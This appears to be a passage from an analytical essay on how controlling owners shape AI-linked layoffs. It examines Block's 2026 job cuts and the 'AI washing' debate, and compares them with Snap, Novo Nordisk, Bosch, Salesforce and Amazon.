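On 26 February 2026, Block, which owns the payments service Square and the money app Cash App, announced the largest job cut among these founder-controlled companies, from more than 10,000 staff to just under 6,000. Co-founder Jack Dorsey runs the company, and no activist campaign preceded the cut.

Block's *Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that a month after the announcement, Dorsey held one million ordinary shares and 47.8 million shares with ten votes each. These shares carry 42.2 percent of the votes and make up about 8.2 percent of all the stock, and so of the cash-flow rights. Dorsey has no majority alone, but the other co-founder, James McKelvey, has 10.5 percent of the votes, and together they can outvote everyone else. Dorsey's board seat runs until 2028.

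Dorsey's position is a good test of whether secure control frees a founder from the share price. Dorsey has been in charge of Block since 2009 and takes a salary of $2.75 a year and no share awards. A $100 investment in Block at the end of 2020 was worth about $30 five years later, while the same sum in a group of similar companies was worth $229. Block's other top executives receive most of their pay in shares, and from 2026 the company expects to pay them bonuses tied to gross profit and operating income. So although nobody can easily remove Dorsey, the people planning the cut had reason to care about this year's results. If the cut damages the company, Dorsey bears about 8% of the loss.

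Dorsey attributed the layoffs to AI tools combined with "smaller and flatter teams", and said the business was strong. Gross profit had risen 24 percent in the previous quarter. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) quotes his prediction that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and his explanation that it was better to get there "on our own terms" than to react later. The owner in the earlier pilot example reasons the same way, starting at once because rivals will take a late starter's customers. By June 2026 the prediction looked too bold, at least for Britain, where few businesses using AI reported that it had reduced their headcount.

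Block cut jobs in a single step after a long period of using AI. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, that staff had worked with Goose, an AI agent the company built itself, for about 18 months. She reported a 40 percent gain in developer productivity since September and said that a lending risk model, which used to take a full quarter to build, had taken a fraction of that time. Managers planned the cuts to keep systems reliable, retain compliance and risk staff, and keep new products on schedule.

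### AI or over-hiring?

Several facts suggest that AI was only part of the reason Block cut nearly half its staff. The company had already cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Less than three weeks before it announced the larger cut, *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026), from the unrelated news site The Block, relayed a report that annual performance reviews put up to a tenth of the staff at risk. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024 as its shares lagged. Dorsey conceded to critics that Block "over-hired during COVID" by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, though DL News quotes him as saying the company corrected this in mid-2024. In December 2026 he gave another reason, a chain of command that slowed the flow of information,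 according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026).

Ahuja's answer to the sceptics is that gross profit per employee rose from about $500,000 in 2019 to $1 million in 2025 and should reach about $2 million in 2026. But the 2026 increase would prove little about AI, because job cuts alone raise the ratio. Block's forecasts imply gross profit of about $10.35 billion in 2025. Even with no growth, dividing that by 6,000 employees instead of 10,197 would raise the figure from about $1 million each to $1.7 million, whether AI had taken over the work of those who left or the company had never needed them.

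Critics call the second possibility "AI washing", meaning that a company presents ordinary cost-cutting as a result of AI. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes this suspicion about Block. Angelo cites a January 2026 Oxford Economics report, which found that many layoffs chief executives linked to AI resulted from past over-hiring. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that less than 1 percent of job losses in 2025 were directly attributable to AI. Both claims predate the cuts at Block and Snap, and AI tools have improved quickly since.

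The prospect of a higher share price gives managers a motive to cite AI for job cuts, whatever the real cause. Block's shares rose by nearly 18 percent the day after its announcement, and Snap's by roughly 8 percent in early trading on the day of Spiegel's memo. A founder with a large stake gains from such a rise even without planning to sell, for example because the company can then pay its staff with fewer new shares.

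Neither jump shows what investors thought of the layoffs alone, though. Block published strong quarterly results the same evening and raised its 2026 forecast. Snap told investors the same day to expect a core profit of about $233 million for the first quarter, above the $186.8 million analysts had expected. Even a price change caused only by the layoffs would show only what investors expected, and by Stein's reasoning they see salary savings sooner than the harm from losing experienced people. Snap's fall in November does not settle the question either, because it followed news about users and revenue.

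### Block nine months later

Shaju and Srivastava (2026) report in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* that Block's third-quarter gross profit was 22 percent higher than a year before and its adjusted operating income had nearly doubled to $923 million. The company has recorded $495 million in charges for the February cuts and expects to save $800 million to $900 million a year, so the savings should cover the charges in about seven months. Dorsey told investors in August that the smaller company was developing and shipping products faster, according to Adams (2026) in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*.

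Block's gross profit grew about as fast after the cut as before it (24 percent). The company has kept growing with far fewer people for three quarters, though some of that growth comes from products that the larger workforce built.

Losses on transactions, loans and customers' unpaid balances rose 65.6 percent to $601.7 million, much faster than gross profit. Shaju and Srivastava attribute the increase to the growth of Cash App's lending and banking, and Ahuja says customers are repaying well. More lending normally raises losses, but weaker checks on borrowers would too, and outsiders could not easily distinguish the two causes using the quarterly figures.

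On 4 November, the day after these results, Block began cutting jobs again. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays Business Insider's reporting, says the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and a group that produces training and other content. Block has not disclosed how many jobs are affected. In its message to staff, it referred to "better tools to handle routine tasks" without naming AI. The cuts to risk operations raise doubts about managers' promise in February to preserve the company's ability to manage risk, although a team can lose routine work and still do its job.

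In February, Dorsey had defended making one deep cut by arguing that repeated rounds of layoffs destroy morale and trust. Implicit insurance, the unwritten promise of steady work, depends on that trust. Block's staff have now seen two rounds in nine months, after two more in the previous two years. Having a founder who controls the company and has stayed for 17 years evidently did not make the promise easier to keep. The remaining staff have more reason to look for other jobs, and the best of them can leave most easily. So far, Block's published results show no sign of this harm.

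There is little evidence that Block regretted the February cuts enough to reverse them. Within a few weeks it had rehired about four people, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026), and one of them said the company had blamed a clerical error. That is about 0.1 percent of the more than 4,000 people it cut. The low rate could mean that Block no longer needs the work, or that it is hiring different people to do it. Ahuja said Block would keep hiring in sales and AI engineering.

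### Foundations in a hurry

The foundation-owned companies in the news have cut more jobs than Block, mainly for reasons other than AI. On 10 September 2025, Novo Nordisk (2025), the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, announced that it would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs, around 5,000 of them in Denmark. It said that rapid expansion had made it costly and complicated while the market for obesity drugs became more competitive, and did not mention AI. It expected to save 8 billion kroner a year by the end of 2026 and spend the money on research, marketing and other plans for growth. Because of the cost of the cuts, it lowered its forecast of profit growth for 2025 from 10–16 percent to 4–10 percent.

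The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls Novo Nordisk through two classes of share, wanted to move faster than the company's board did. In October 2025 the chairman, Helge Lund, announced that he and six other directors would step down, leaving five. Hipwell and Parker (2025), in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*, report that the company proposed Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's head and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, as the new chairman, with a shareholders' vote set for 14 November. Sørensen said of the dispute, "It was a matter of speed and scope." He thought the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market.

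This is strong evidence that owners who never sell are not always more patient than others. The foundation acted much as an activist fund would have, except that it already had the votes. Novo Nordisk was still profitable at the time, but its shares had fallen 56 percent in a year and its American rival Eli Lilly had overtaken it in weight-loss drugs. In Thomsen and colleagues' Danish data, foundations seemed to lose patience after a loss-making year, whereas Novo Nordisk's foundation lost patience when the company fell behind a rival. An equally determined foundation might push its company to adopt AI quickly if it believed that competitors were pulling ahead, though this dispute was not about how carefully to test a new technology.

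Bosch, where a separate trust, rather than the foundation, holds most of the votes, has been slower. In September 2025, Bosch said it expected to cut about 13,000 jobs by the end of 2030, beyond the cuts it had already announced, mainly in the division that supplies carmakers. It blamed weak demand for cars, the decline of diesel engines, slow sales of hydrogen technology and fierce price competition. It also named AI as one way to raise productivity in its factories and engineering offices, alongside cheaper materials and better logistics. AI might eventually remove jobs there too, but it was a minor part of Bosch's explanation for these cuts.

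The division also has to fund most of its investment itself. This fits the general pattern of foundations avoiding share issues that would dilute their control. A listed rival in the same position might have raised money from shareholders and put off the cuts, or its shareholders might have demanded deeper cuts.

Some of Bosch's cuts shrank during negotiations with employee representatives. The table uses figures from Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that tracks large job losses. Eurofound updated them until February 2026.

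| Bosch site | Jobs to go under the first plan | Jobs to go under the agreement | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reutlingen and Kusterdingen | 1,100 | 950 | Early and phased retirement, voluntary severance, transfers, unfilled vacancies; €650 million of investment by 2029 |
| Bühl/Bühlertal | 1,550 | 1,100 (1,200 according to the union) | Partial and early retirement, severance |
| Waiblingen | 560 | 560 | Plant closes at the end of 2028; about 220 jobs on offer at other sites |

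Such agreements fit the theory of implicit insurance under a patient owner. But large German companies have to negotiate mass layoffs with works councils whoever owns them, so Bosch's terms alone cannot show how much of the restraint came from its owners rather than from the law and the union.

### Companies without a controlling owner

Salesforce and Amazon give each share one vote, and no shareholder controls either company. Salesforce cut its customer support workforce by 4,000 as AI took over some of the work, and its co-founder and chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company "needs less heads". Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and its finance chief said the aim was to reduce costs. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said in 2025 that AI would probably mean a smaller workforce.

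| Company | Who controls it | Announced job cuts | Timing | Main reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Two co-founders with 53 percent of the votes | More than 4,000 (about 40 percent) | February 2026, largely at once | AI and flatter teams |
| Snap | Two co-founders with nearly all the votes | About 1,000 (16 percent of full-time staff) | April 2026, at once | Reaching a profit, with help from AI |
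| Novo Nordisk | A foundation | About 9,000 (11 percent) | From September 2025, savings by the end of 2026 | Complexity and competition |
| Bosch | A trust and a foundation | About 13,000 more (3 percent) | By the end of 2030 | Weak demand and high costs |
| Salesforce | No controlling owner | 4,000 in customer support | By February 2026 | AI took over some of the work |
| Amazon | No controlling owner | 16,000 corporate jobs | January 2026 | Reducing costs |

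Both founder-controlled and widely held companies have linked job cuts to AI, so neither kind of ownership is necessary for such a decision. The six cases do not support a ranking by owner, because the four American companies sell software or online services, where AI already does much of the work, while the two foundation-owned ones make drugs and car parts. With the same owners, Bosch might have made cuts more like Block's if it wrote software in California.

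Snap and Block both employ people in several countries, which allows a small comparison of job cuts under the same owner. Within each company, the founders and the plan were the same, but the speed of the cuts depended on where employees worked. In April, Snap's American employees who were losing their jobs were due to get an email within an hour of Spiegel's memo, while Snap said it would follow "local processes" elsewhere. In Block's November round, some people left with a severance package while others entered a consultation first.
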